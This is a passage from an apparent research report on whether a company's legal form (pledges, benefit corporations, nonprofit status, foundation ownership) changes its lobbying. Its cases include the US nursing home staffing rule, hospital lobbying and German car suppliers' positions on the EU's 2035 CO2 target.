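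These results are compatible with the gap between signatories and other companies in the Global Compact study, because He and colleagues compare each company with itself in other years. A selection effect could produce both results. If public commitments mostly identify companies that already favour stricter rules, signatories will differ from non-signatories, but a company that starts talking more about a cause won't change how it lobbies. The studies differ in too many other ways, including the countries and kinds of commitment they cover, for the comparison to show whether this is the explanation.

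### Environmental records and the direction of lobbying

A company's environmental record is harder to fake than a pledge, and it also affects how much a new rule would cost the company. Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2015), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, studied US climate lobbying from 2006 to 2009, when Congress was considering major limits on greenhouse gases. Their data contain 3,194 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 460 of these include climate lobbying. They first estimated whether a company would lobby on climate, and then how much it would spend if it did.

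Companies with higher emissions were more likely to lobby. Among those that did, holding size and other factors constant, spending was lowest at about 0.8 million tons of emissions a year and rose above and below that level. In 2008, Exxon Mobil spent an estimated $29 million and was responsible for 306 million tons. Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility that stockholders had sued over its political gift in the 1970s, spent about $27 million and was responsible for 4.26 million tons. It supported a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits, and in 2009 it left the U.S. Chamber of Commerce over the Chamber's opposition to carbon regulation.

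The U-shape also appeared when the researchers looked only at the most polluting industries, and when they compared companies with themselves over time. They infer that clean companies were lobbying for regulation that would hurt their dirtier rivals. Pacific Gas and Electric fits that account, but the data show only how much companies spent, not which side they took, so a clean company that fought a bill would look the same as one that supported it. Delmas and colleagues also counted the whole sum in any filing that mentioned climate as climate lobbying, which can overstate the spending. They could not include what companies spent through trade associations.

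Kwon, Lowry and Verardo (2025), in *Environmental lobbying, innovation, and the green transition*, tried to infer whether companies were lobbying for or against environmental protection. They examined lobbying filings by listed US companies from 1999 to 2020 and the personal political donations of the lobbyists named in them. They classed a lobbyist as Democratic or Republican if more than 75 percent of that person's donations to the two parties went to one of them. They counted environmental filings as "green" if the lobbyists were overwhelmingly Democratic and "brown" if they were overwhelmingly Republican. They reasoned that the parties are sharply divided on the environment and that lobbyists mostly work with politicians on their own side.

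The researchers found no tendency for companies that invent green technology to lobby for rules that would increase demand for it, although these companies could gain from such rules. Among companies that lobbied, 18.7 percent of those with recent green patents did some green lobbying in a given year and 21.2 percent did some brown lobbying. A company's existing business predicted its lobbying much better than its green patents did. The more its annual filing described environmentally friendly operations, the greener its lobbying. This measure accounted for 72 to 75 percent of what the statistical model could explain, compared with 3 percent or less for green patents.

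Kwon and colleagues also used a natural experiment. From December 2009 to March 2012, the US patent office offered faster review for green inventions. As a result, companies that already worked on green technology obtained more green patents, but the direction of their lobbying did not change. The interests of their existing business apparently still outweighed what they stood to gain from future environmental rules.

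Another of their tests compared companies that had committed to net-zero emissions targets through the Science Based Targets initiative with companies that had not. After allowing for size, industry and other differences, the committed companies directed no more of their lobbying towards green causes than the others did. This conflicts with the Global Compact result, but not decisively. The pledge data start only in 2016, and a few years of data could miss a moderate effect. The comparison also accounts for how green each company's operations already were, which the EU study could not do. The same adjustment might remove part of the gap between Global Compact signatories and other companies.

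The method can misclassify filings because a lobbyist's party doesn't always indicate what the client wants. A wind power company might hire a Republican to win over Republican senators, and an oil company might hire a Democrat to soften a Democratic bill. Also, the method could classify only 15,120 of 37,171 environmental filings, and it labeled 57 percent of those brown.

The labels still seem to reflect real differences between companies. Companies that put a larger share of their lobbying into brown causes later released more toxic chemicals. A share one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies, was associated with emissions 24 percent higher the next year and 20 percent higher in the third year. Republican-leaning lobbying on other subjects did not predict emissions, so the result is unlikely to reflect a company's general politics.

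Investors seem to make little use of information about how companies lobby. Kwon and colleagues found that signatories of the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment were no less likely to own shares in companies that lobbied against environmental rules. This is a bad sign for benefit corporations, because only their stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. If these signatories don't avoid companies that fight environmental rules, they seem unlikely to sue a benefit corporation for doing so.

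### From voluntary pledges to legal duties

The gap between signatories and other companies, even if measured perfectly, would not show what a legal duty does. Suppose that, of 100 companies, 40 would support a strict rule and 60 would oppose it, whether or not they signed a voluntary pledge. If 30 of the supporters and 10 of the opponents sign, 75 percent of signatories support the rule, compared with 17 percent of the other companies. That is a difference of 58 percentage points, even though the pledge changed no company's position. If a law then required all 100 companies to become benefit corporations, and the legal duty was as ineffective as the pledge, support would stay at 40 percent.

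The same caution applies when a study finds no gap in lobbying between companies that signed a pledge and those that did not. A company can usually sign a pledge without changing who controls it or what its directors may be sued for. A legal duty at least protects directors who want to support a costly rule, and a mission guardian can replace directors who do not. Science-based targets could therefore have no effect on lobbying even if a trust with power over the board had a large effect.

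Pledges could also affect lobbying more than a weak legal duty does. A public target gives journalists, customers and employees grounds to criticize a company that lobbies against it. A Delaware PBC, however, need not publish its report to stockholders, and its directors can defend almost any informed decision. The studies of pledges therefore cannot set even an upper or lower limit on the effect of legal form.

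### What a study of changing legal form would need

Economists have studied a related change in directors' duties, the constituency statutes passed by many US states. These laws let or encourage directors to consider employees and other groups besides stockholders. Because states passed them at different times, researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in companies under a new statute with the change over the same years in companies without a new one. Suppose companies under a new statute go from supporting 30 percent of strict safety bills to 45 percent, while similar companies elsewhere go from 30 to 40 percent. The estimated effect is 5 percentage points, because support would probably have risen by 10 points anyway.

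*Stakeholder Orientation and the Cost of Debt* (2017) explains why these laws suit such a test. Companies are often incorporated in one state and headquartered in another, so a local boom or slump is less likely to distort the result. Legislators also did not pass the statutes to make borrowing cheaper, so any effect on borrowing costs was probably unintended. A study described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024) used the same design to examine how efficiently companies invest in labour, but neither study covers lobbying.

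Applying the design to lobbying would be harder. Companies may have lobbied for the statutes, and a state's politics could affect both its company law and the safety bills before its legislature. Lobbying records also start too late to study the older statutes. Machine-readable federal reports begin in 1999. He and colleagues collected records from four states' legislative websites, and only Colorado's go back as far as 1995. A statute that permits directors to consider other groups is also weaker than a PBC's duty to balance those groups' interests.

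A direct study would follow companies that became PBCs, or stopped being PBCs, and compare them with similar companies that kept their form. It would need each company's positions on comparable rules for several years before and after the change, including positions taken through trade associations. It would also need an estimate of what each rule would cost each company. Otherwise, if a heater maker redesigned its products and became a PBC in the same year, researchers could mistake the effect of a change in compliance costs for an effect of the new charter.

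The hardest requirement to meet is that companies change their legal form for reasons unrelated to politics. A company that converts because its new chief executive cares about safety would probably have lobbied differently anyway. One solution is to compare companies whose stockholders narrowly approved a conversion with companies whose stockholders narrowly rejected one, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike, but such close votes are probably rare.

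The disclosure records of the five states are the most promising place to start, because they cover both PBCs and conventional corporations. But small samples would still be a problem outside fields such as hospitals, where different legal forms are common. Suppose a study followed nineteen companies through a change of form, the same number as the listed PBCs in the charter study. If support for strict rules rose from 50 to 70 percent, that would be a difference of only about four companies.

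## Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals and nursing homes

US health care is the largest setting in which nonprofit and for-profit organisations sell the same service under the same rules. Both kinds of hospitals and nursing homes treat similar patients and bill the same public insurers. There are thousands of them, so small sample size is less of a problem than in research on benefit corporations. If having no stockholders makes an organisation more likely to support costly safety rules, nonprofit hospitals and nursing homes should lobby for such rules more, or against them less, than for-profit ones do.

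### Hospital lobbying by ownership

In *Patterns of Federal Lobbying by the Hospital Industry*, Korostoff-Larsson, Shore and Taylor (2026) found that 355 hospitals, health systems and hospital associations reported spending a total of $116 million on lobbying in 2024. The 295 hospitals and health systems spent $70.6 million of this, and the associations spent the rest. Nonprofit and public hospitals, which the researchers grouped together, accounted for 77.2 percent of the spending by hospitals and systems, close to their 76.3 percent share of US community hospitals.

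Among systems that lobbied, median spending was $120,000 for both for-profits and nonprofits. The mean was higher for for-profits, at $688,000 compared with $202,000 for nonprofits, because a few very large for-profit chains pull it up. The table lists some of the biggest spenders of each kind, and its last column divides their spending by their approximate number of hospitals.

| Health system | Ownership | Hospitals | Federal lobbying, 2024 | Per hospital |
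|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select Medical | For-profit | 100 | $5.50 million | $55,000 |
| HCA | For-profit | 180 | $3.01 million | $17,000 |
| Advocate Health | Nonprofit | 69 | $2.42 million | $35,000 |
| Tenet Healthcare | For-profit | 50 | $2.20 million | $44,000 |
| Ascension Health | Nonprofit | 94 | $2.16 million | $23,000 |
| Trinity Health | Nonprofit | 90 | $1.65 million | $18,000 |
| Mass General Brigham | Nonprofit | 16 | $1.22 million | $76,000 |
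| Encompass Health | For-profit | 150 | $1.20 million | $8,000 |
| Mayo Clinic | Nonprofit | 16 | $1.05 million | $66,000 |

The last column is only a rough guide because hospitals vary in size, but it shows no sign that nonprofits limit their lobbying. Mass General Brigham spent more than four times as much per hospital as HCA. All five nonprofits in the table reported spending more than $1 million, the most that the numerical test in tax law would allow a single charity, so that law does not seem to stop large systems from lobbying the federal government.

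These figures cover one year and do not show which side each system took. Much of the industry's lobbying is also about money rather than safety. Korostoff-Larsson and colleagues mention payment rules, a drug discount programme and, in 2025, a campaign against limits on the taxes that states use to help fund Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nonprofit hospitals also have a valuable tax exemption to defend, which comes with their legal form. Large health lobbies included that exemption among the subjects they reported in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Premium ACA Credits Top Health Lobbying Disclosures* (2026).

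A 2021 accounting study found that lobbying was associated with higher employee salaries in nonprofit hospitals and with a higher return on assets (profit relative to the value of what the hospital owns) in for-profit hospitals. In both, lobbying was also associated with lower costs for uncompensated care, meaning treatment that nobody pays for. Government hospitals showed no significant relationship on any of the three measures. The researchers concluded that nonprofits lobby to protect their employees and for-profits lobby to benefit their investors.

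That would fit Glaeser's argument that nonprofits often come to resemble cooperatives run for their elite workers, although a rise in overall salaries could go to cleaners as easily as to surgeons. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a hospital that is getting richer can afford both better pay and more lobbyists. The result on uncompensated care is even harder to interpret, because a hospital will have fewer patients who cannot pay if it successfully lobbies for wider insurance coverage or if it finds ways to turn such patients away.

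### Charity care and unprofitable services

Ownership changes some of what hospitals do for patients. Brookings' *The governance costs of hospitals without owners* compares nonprofit and for-profit hospitals from 2012 to 2017, matched on factors such as size, patients and local market. The nonprofits provided about 36 percent more charity care. Without matching, the difference almost disappears, with charity care at about 1.2 percent at the typical general hospital of either kind. Because charity care is such a small item, even the 36 percent difference is small in absolute terms.

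The nonprofits differed much more in how they used their money. They invested 104 percent more in land and buildings than comparable for-profit hospitals and held roughly six times as much cash. Some of the building may have served patients, but economists would also expect this pattern from an organisation that cannot pay its surplus to owners.

Eighty-nine hospitals in the Brookings data converted from nonprofit to for-profit. Their cash showed no unusual movement in the three years before conversion, then fell in the first year afterwards by about $20 million, or 60 percent of what the typical converting hospital had held. Brookings does not claim that conversion caused the drop, because hospitals choose to convert and often join a chain at the same time. These hospitals would still make a good sample for a study of lobbying, since each has a record under both legal forms.

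Nonprofit hospitals are also more likely to offer low-profit services, such as psychiatric emergency care. Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols studied 2,500 urban hospitals from 2004 to 2019 and found that these services were 6.2 percentage points more common at nonprofits than at similar for-profits, and 9 points more common at government hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive. But where for-profits had a larger share of the local market, nonprofits focused more on profitable services such as heart surgery.

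If competition pulls nonprofits away from their mission, they have a reason to want rules that also apply to their competitors. Nonprofit nursing home providers had a chance to ask for such rules when the federal government moved to regulate staffing.

### The federal staffing rule for nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued the rule. This federal agency oversees Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and nursing homes that take money from either programme must follow its standards. Federal law already required a licensed nurse at all hours, a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day, and enough nursing to meet residents' needs. CMS's *Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2024) replaced the vague parts of these requirements with numbers. The agency argued that chronic understaffing was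 endangering some of the homes' 1.2 million residents.

The new rule required every home to have a registered nurse on site around the clock and to provide an average of at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 hours from nurse aides. A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours of nursing a day, with at least 55 from registered nurses and 245 from aides. The other 48 could come from either group or from licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses. In a home with 40 residents, the 0.55-hour minimum would have come to only 22 hours a day, so the round-the-clock requirement would have been stricter.

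Homes outside rural areas had until May 2026 to meet the round-the-clock and total-hours requirements, and until May 2027 to meet the minimums for registered nurses and aides. The deadlines for rural homes were 2027 and 2029. A home could apply for an exemption if the local nursing workforce was at least 20 percent below the national average. It also had to show that it was trying to hire, document its spending on staff and tell residents that it fell short. CMS expected more than 79 percent of homes to need more staff.

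The agency itemised the costs again when it later withdrew the rule, using the same method as in 2024. According to CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), full compliance in 2024 would have cost about $4.6 billion a year:

- $349 million for round-the-clock registered nurses
- $1.37 billion for the minimum of 3.48 total hours
- $2.91 billion for the separate minimums for registered nurses and aides

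The estimated cost from 2025 to 2034, allowing for phased deadlines and rising wages, was $55.1 billion. The agency compared this with $3.3 billion in savings for Medicare. That comparison understates the benefits because it excludes savings to other insurers and any dollar value for improvements in residents' health.

CMS could not tell who would bear the cost. Homes might accept lower profits, cut other spending or charge more, and if they passed on the whole cost, Medicaid would pay 67 percent of it. A for-profit home with a healthy margin could cover some of the cost by paying its investors less, but a nonprofit has no investors, so once it has used up any surplus it must cut services or find more income.

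These estimates do not separate nonprofit from for-profit homes. Research has usually found that nonprofit homes have more nursing staff per resident, which suggests that they had less hiring to do. That would make them much like Alder, the invented heater maker, when it already fitted the switch to most of its heaters.

Alder, the heater maker, could raise its prices once the heater rule took effect, but a nursing home cannot raise its own Medicaid rate, which the state sets. If thousands of homes began hiring at once, wages would also rise for homes that already had enough staff. For a home that provides 348 hours of nursing a day, an extra $2 an hour comes to about $254,000 a year. A well-staffed nonprofit could therefore lose money from the staffing rule without hiring anyone.

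### How the two associations responded

LeadingAge represents more than 5,000 nonprofit and other "mission-driven" organisations that serve older people. The American Health Care Association (AHCA) represents most of the country's skilled nursing homes, and the majority of its members are for-profit. AHCA and its assisted-living arm comment on rules jointly as AHCA/NCAL.

In March 2021, two years before the proposal, AHCA and LeadingAge jointly asked for part of it in a reform plan, announced in *Nursing Homes Release Reform Agenda To Address Systemic Issues* (2021). They supported a new federal requirement for a registered nurse on staff 24 hours a day, citing research that links more registered nurse hours to better care (AHCA/NCAL, *Care For Our Seniors Act*). The 24-hour nurse requirement was the cheapest part of what CMS later required, at less than 8 percent of the yearly cost.

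CMS published its draft in September 2023. It included the round-the-clock nurse and the separate minimums for registered nurses and aides, and asked whether to add a minimum for total hours. Both associations objected at length. The main points in the comments from LeadingAge (2023) and AHCA/NCAL (2023) compare as follows:

| Issue | LeadingAge | AHCA/NCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | Do not proceed without enough workers and funding | Rescind the proposal |
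| Round-the-clock registered nurse | Possible three years after CMS can assure workers and funding | Withdraw it, or at least allow remote access to a nurse |
| Separate minimums for nurses and aides | Possible five years after CMS can assure workers and funding | Withdraw them, or at least allow five years plus extra time to hire |
| Minimum of 3.48 total hours | Oppose | Oppose |
| CMS's legal authority | No challenge | CMS lacks authority from Congress |
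| Estimated yearly cost | $7.14 billion | $6.8 billion |

LeadingAge's stated position was the milder of the two, because it described conditions under which it could accept the standards. CMS was unlikely to meet those conditions soon, because it could not supply tens of thousands of workers, and higher Medicaid rates would have required action by the states or new federal money. In practice, both associations were asking the agency not to adopt the rule it had written.

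They also gave mostly the same reasons. Both argued that there were too few workers to hire and no money to pay them, and that homes would respond by turning residents away or closing. Both wanted licensed practical nurses to count towards the minimums for registered nurses, and said the rule would hurt a racially diverse part of the workforce. According to LeadingAge, both signed a letter on that subject in October 2023, along with the Association of Jewish Aging Services and the National Rural Health Association.

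Each letter also relied on a study CMS had commissioned from the research firm Abt Associates. The study found "no obvious plateau" where quality stopped improving and no staffing level below which it fell sharply. The associations took this to mean that CMS had no basis for its numbers. But AHCA/NCAL acknowledged that the study also found that quality and safety rose with staffing. If care improves steadily as staff are added, any minimum will be somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit, but it could still improve care.

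The clearest difference in substance was over CMS's legal authority. AHCA/NCAL argued that Congress had already set the staffing standard for nursing homes and had not authorised CMS to impose a much stricter one. LeadingAge's letter did not dispute CMS's power to act.

But LeadingAge was not consistently more open to oversight. It opposed letting union representatives help prepare each home's required assessment of its staffing needs. It also opposed requiring states to publish the share of Medicaid payments that goes to the pay of care workers and support staff. Such figures might have been expected to help nonprofits, which have no stockholders to enrich, but LeadingAge argued that readers would wrongly assume homes had kept the rest, when they might have spent it on private rooms or better ventilation.

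Hospitals also opposed the staffing mandate. The American Hospital Association represents about 5,000 hospitals, most of which must be nonprofit or public given the make-up of the industry. Before the draft appeared, it and AHCA had already written to the agency in *AHA, AHCA Letter to CMS Opposing Mandated Nursing Home Staffing Ratios* (2023). Hospitals hire from the same pool of nurses as nursing homes, so they too stood to lose from higher demand for nurses.

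### The lawsuits and the repeal

CMS finalised the rule in May 2024 and made it stricter than the draft by adding the minimum of 3.48 total hours that both associations had opposed. LeadingAge, AHCA and Republican-led states all went to court, according to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025). In its letter, LeadingAge had been open to the standards once workers and funding were available. Its lawsuit was a harder position, because a win would remove the standards even if the funding came later.

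In 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the round-the-clock requirement and the minimum hours, in a case named after AHCA. The court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. AHCA/NCAL had made that argument in its comments. A federal court in Iowa also ruled against the standards that June, in a case led by Kansas.

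Congress then barred CMS from enforcing the staffing standards until September 30, 2034, in a law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. In December, CMS repealed the standards and restored the old requirement of a registered nurse for eight hours a day, effective February 2, 2026. The agency cited the court rulings, the shortage of nurses and the risk of closures in rural and tribal areas. It left in place the requirement for states to report how much Medicaid money goes to workers' pay, which is due to start in 2028.

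Supporters of the standards have since tried to revive them through Congress. AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, endorsed a bill in March 2026 that would bring back the 3.48-hour standard.

### Worker shortages and funding as a defence

The nonprofits say they opposed the rule because they could not have complied with it, though they share its aim. When the draft came out, Katie Smith Sloan, the president of LeadingAge, said there were "simply no people to hire" (LeadingAge, 2023). If that was true, a charity devoted to older people had good reason to fight the rule, because a home that closes for lack of nurses can't care for them.

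The evidence for the shortage is mixed. LeadingAge did not measure a shortfall when it compared 193,100 openings a year for registered nurses with projected workforce growth of only 177,400 over the whole decade. Openings arise whenever nurses retire or leave the occupation, so employers could fill every one and the workforce might still grow by only 177,400. Better evidence is that nursing schools turned away more than 91,000 qualified applications in one academic year because they had too few teachers.

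However, CMS estimated that the draft's minimum hours would require 76,376 more nurse aides but only 12,639 more registered nurses. Aides need far less training, so a home that offered better wages could attract them from other jobs within months. The main obstacle to hiring them was probably money.

The funding argument is stronger. LeadingAge noted that Medicaid, the main payer for long-term care, covers on average about 84 percent of its cost. At that rate, a home that spends $300 a day on a Medicaid resident receives $252 and must find the other $48 elsewhere before it hires more staff. The draft rule came with $75 million for a recruitment campaign, less than 2 percent of what CMS estimated the rule would cost in one year. CMS said it would welcome talks with states about higher Medicaid rates, but it did not promise increases.

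Funding was just as much a problem for many for-profit homes. AHCA/NCAL reported that nearly 60 percent of all nursing homes had negative operating margins, and that homes with more Medicaid residents were less likely to meet the proposed standards. Nonprofit and for-profit homes that depended on Medicaid faced similar financial constraints. Commercial exposure, regardless of legal form, can therefore explain why the associations agreed.

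LeadingAge thus opposed the rule slightly more conditionally than AHCA at first, but about as firmly by the time of the lawsuits, and largely for the same reasons. This is evidence against the idea that nonprofit status by itself leads organisations to support a costly safety rule. It is weaker evidence against Glaeser and Shleifer's theory of nonprofit incentives, because managers who sincerely expected the rule to close homes would have felt little reluctance to fight it.

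A fully funded rule would have been a better test. The nonprofit and for-profit associations both signed the 2021 reform plan, which supported a round-the-clock nurse as part of a package that included more funding. This suggests that the two might also have taken the same position on a funded rule.

### Disagreement inside an association

An association's letter is a poor guide to what each member thinks. LeadingAge needs a position that thousands of organisations can accept, and the members who would lose most from a rule have the strongest reason to press their case. A wealthy nonprofit home in a city with plenty of nurses might have welcomed the standards, or at least not minded them. LeadingAge Kansas, whose members include more than 100 nonprofit nursing homes and hospital care units, stressed worker shortages in rural areas and years of inadequate Medicaid rates.

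LeadingAge's comments contain traces of such differences. CMS had offered rural homes more time, which presumably would have pleased members like those in Kansas. LeadingAge objected that city homes would first hire staff away from rural areas, and that rural homes would then have to rush to win them back. It asked for a single later deadline for all homes, which meant it did not have to choose between its urban and rural members.

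Researchers could learn much more from the public record. CMS received 46,520 comments on its draft rule, many of which may have come from individual homes, and it has payroll data showing how many hours their staff work. Researchers could match the comments to each home's ownership and staffing, estimate what the rule would have cost that home, and check whether nonprofits were more likely to support it than for-profit homes facing similar costs.

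## Foundation-controlled companies: German car suppliers and Mozilla

Foundations own most of the shares in Bosch, ZF and Mahle, three of Germany's largest car suppliers. Unlike nonprofit hospitals, these companies are for-profit. They face the same EU rule as publicly traded rivals, a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each carmaker sells. The rule concerns pollution, not safety in the narrow sense. Suppliers do not have to meet the limit, but it affects how many engine parts and gearboxes their customers buy.

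### Who holds the capital and the votes

The charitable Robert Bosch Stiftung owns about 94 percent of the share capital of Bosch, the world's largest maker of car parts, and receives dividends in proportion. A trust called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG holds most of the votes because the foundation transferred its own votes to it, as Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains. The founder's family gave most of its stake to two nonprofit bodies and kept 0.001 percent of the shares, which carry around 7 percent of the votes, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung (2020).

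Bosch says the trust's task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence and financial independence. The trust's partners have included former Bosch chief executives, such as Franz Fehrenbach. The foundation takes no part in running the business, and says this separation lets it work for the common good "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices". The charity that owns Bosch has therefore given up the votes needed to change how the company lobbies. Anthropic also separates votes from economic rights, but it does so to give a public mission more power over the company.

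The Zeppelin Foundation owns 93.8 percent of ZF, which is best known for its gearboxes, and another foundation owns the rest, according to ZF. The city of Friedrichshafen, where ZF has its headquarters, runs the Zeppelin Foundation in trust. The city's mayor sits on ZF's supervisory board and has obvious reasons to care about jobs at the city's main employer. Mahle, first known for its pistons, has a structure closer to Bosch's. Its charitable foundation owns 99.9 percent of the shares, while a small separate association holds the voting rights.

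Continental of Germany and Valeo of France are listed conventional corporations, although one family owns a large part of Continental.

None of the three German companies has owners whose purpose is to reduce car emissions. The comparison can therefore show whether a company lobbies more gently when profit-seeking stockholders don't control it, but not whether a climate mission would have that effect.

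### The 2035 standard and its revisions

In July 2021, the European Commission proposed cutting the carbon dioxide limit for new cars, then 95 grams per kilometre, by 55 percent in 2030 and to zero in 2035. The zero limit would in effect have ended sales of new petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids. Suppliers had particular reason to worry, because a carmaker can switch to selling electric cars, but a supplier that makes pistons can't sell them for use in electric cars. A combustion powertrain has around 12,000 components and an electric one only a few hundred, according to InfluenceMap's *European Automotive Suppliers & EU Climate Policy* (2022).

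EU negotiators provisionally agreed on the zero limit in October 2022. The German government then threatened to abstain in the final vote unless the law allowed e-fuels, which are synthetic fuels made from hydrogen and carbon dioxide. The version adopted in April 2023 kept the 2035 target but exempted cars that run on e-fuels, according to InfluenceMap's *Policy Overview*.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed lowering the 2035 target from a 100 percent cut from 2021 levels to a 90 percent cut. Three of the European Parliament's political groups agreed on 87.5 percent in October 2026, according to Padeanu, in *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035*. The Parliament's environment committee backed that figure the next month by 48 votes to 30. The committee's version would let carmakers use credits for low-carbon EU steel worth up to 7.5 percent of 2021 emissions, which would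 bring the nominal cut to 95 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026).

The committee voted after heavy pressure from the car industry and EU governments, according to Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026). Durán's *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita* (2026) reported that the Parliament planned a further vote for December. That month, Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026) reported new plans to stop requiring carmakers to offset the remaining 10 percent of emissions.

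### What the suppliers asked for

Bosch opposed a zero limit before the Commission had proposed one. In its reply to an EU consultation in February 2021, it said it did not support any date for reaching zero. In April it suggested to the Commission's climate department that carmakers should get credit for renewable fuels. It argued that the EU would reach its climate targets faster with e-fuels. InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates companies' climate lobbying, counters this by citing the International Energy Agency's view that e-fuels will be scarce and should go to ships and aircraft, which are harder to electrify.

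Bosch's position then softened for a while. In September 2021 Volkmar Denner, its chief executive, gave a speech that InfluenceMap read as a partial shift towards the Commission's proposal. Stefan Hartung replaced Denner in January 2022. According to LobbyMap's *Climate Policy Engagement Analysis*, Hartung said in 2024 that combustion vehicles would be needed for at least another 35 years, and in February 2025 he opposed the 100 percent target and asked for weaker fines for missing the 2025 target. The foundation and the trust were in place throughout, so ownership cannot explain the changes. The new chief executive and slower growth in the electric car market may have contributed.

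The aim Bosch has registered in Germany is milder in tone. The Lobbyregister's *Technologieoffene Durchführung der CO2-Verordnung (EU) für Pkw und leichte Nutzfahrzeuge* (2026) records that Bosch wants a "technology-open" CO2 rule, with monitoring and the right supporting conditions. In this debate, "technology-open" usually means leaving room for combustion engines.

Mahle has been more direct. MAHLE's *Assessment by Arnd Franz, Chairman of the Management Board* (2025) records that its chief executive welcomed the Commission's 90 percent proposal as a first step but complained that it left technologies other than electric cars in a niche. Franz wanted wider use of hybrids and renewable fuels, and MAHLE (2025) called for "genuine technological diversity" instead of new regulations and quotas. According to the Lobbyregister's *Technologieoffene CO2 Flottenregulierungen* (2026), Mahle wants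 the rule to count biofuels and e-fuels and to create a new category for vehicles that run on carbon-neutral fuel.

ZF has concentrated on plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains. It sent a paper on their role under the EU rule to the German government in November 2024 and to members of parliament in July 2026. It also wants the EU to allow cars that run only on e-fuels, and it belongs to the eFuel Alliance. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) puts ZF's 2025 spending on lobbying in Germany at about €645,000.

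In the same entry, ZF asks for a more ambitious policy only once, on how Germany applies the EU's renewable energy law, especially to road transport. Fuel suppliers would probably bear most of the cost, and cleaner fuel would strengthen the case for keeping combustion engines.

Valeo, a listed company, wanted much the same as ZF on hybrids. InfluenceMap's *European Automotive Industry Seeks to Carve Out a Long-Term Role* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Valeo asked the office of a Commission vice-president to recognise a role for plug-in hybrids after 2035 and to adapt their "utility factor". That September, Bosch and ZF also raised concerns about the utility factor with a senior Commission official.

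The utility factor is the share of a plug-in hybrid's driving that regulators assume is battery-powered. In an invented example, a hybrid emits 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre on its engine and none on its battery. Its official figure is 30 grams with a utility factor of 80 percent and 75 grams with a factor of 50 percent. If a carmaker had to average 12 grams and its other cars were all electric, these hybrids could make up 40 percent of its sales in the first case but only 16 percent in the second.

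Data from cars on the road showed that drivers charged their plug-in hybrids less than regulators had assumed. The EU lowered the factor for 2025 and planned to lower it again in 2027. The suppliers were therefore asking the EU not to apply a more accurate measure. InfluenceMap notes that the industry presented this request as a matter of jobs and competitiveness. Transport and Environment, a campaign group, found that plug-in hybrids emitted on average five times as much as official tests indicated.

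Continental's position is harder to establish because it did not have to state one. It reported spending €400,000 to €499,999 on EU lobbying in 2022, according to LobbyFacts' *Continental AG*, while Bosch reported €1 million to €1.25 million for 2020. That is €10 to €13 per million euros of sales at Continental and €14 to €17 at Bosch. The figures are for different years and cover lobbying on every subject, but they show no sign that Bosch's ownership restrained its spending.

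Some of the lobbying went through associations. Bosch sits on the boards of CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, and of the VDA, the German car industry association. ZF is also a member of the VDA. The VDA proposed phasing in the 2030 and 2035 limits over two years. In June 2025 it asked for a 90 percent target for 2035, and the Commission proposed the same target six months later. LobbyMap's *German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA)* gives the association a D for climate lobbying, on a scale from A to F.

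Bosch's InfluenceMap grade rose from D+ in early 2022 to C- in early 2025, although Bosch was again opposing the 2035 target by then. The grade is a poor guide to Bosch's position on this one rule because it covers all climate policy, including carbon taxes, which Hartung appeared to support. InfluenceMap also treats calls for technology neutrality as a way of weakening climate policy, which a company that sincerely expected e-fuels to work would dispute.

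### Ownership or products

Comparable figures for each company's income from combustion parts would make the test much more precise. Without them, it has to rely on what the companies are known to make.

| Company | Owners | Stake in combustion engines | Position on the 2035 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Foundation has most capital, trust has most votes | Fuel pumps and injection valves, alongside electric parts | Against the 100 percent target |
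| ZF | Foundation run by a city | Gearboxes, including for hybrids | Favour plug-in hybrids, allow e-fuel cars |
| Mahle | Foundation has the capital, association has the votes | Pistons and other engine parts | Count renewable fuels, go beyond the 90 percent proposal |
| Valeo | Listed | Some hybrid parts, many parts for any car | Keep plug-in hybrids after 2035 |
| Continental | Listed | Spun off its engine business, keeps tyres | Unclear |

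Ownership does not predict the companies' positions. All three foundation-owned companies wanted a looser rule, and so did Valeo, which is not foundation-owned. What a company sells is a better predictor of what it asks for. ZF makes gearboxes for hybrids and asks for better treatment of hybrids. Mahle makes engine parts and asks for fuels that would keep engines legal.

Bosch's heating business offers another comparison, since it has the same owners as the car parts business. Its British subsidiary Worcester Bosch, which makes gas boilers, supported the UK's 2035 emissions target. But it criticised quotas for heat pumps and asked the government to extend heat pump grants to hybrid systems that include gas boilers, according to LobbyMap. In both heating and cars, the group supported climate targets in general but opposed policies that would shrink the market for products it already sold.

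The strongest evidence that listed companies take different positions comes from the carmakers. Volvo Cars, which had invested heavily in electric cars, defended the 2035 target and left the European carmakers' association in 2022. BMW opposed the target. Stellantis tried to weaken it in 2022, then supported it in 2024, though its chief executive stressed that subsidies were still needed. All three are listed, so their legal form cannot explain why they disagreed or why Stellantis changed its position.

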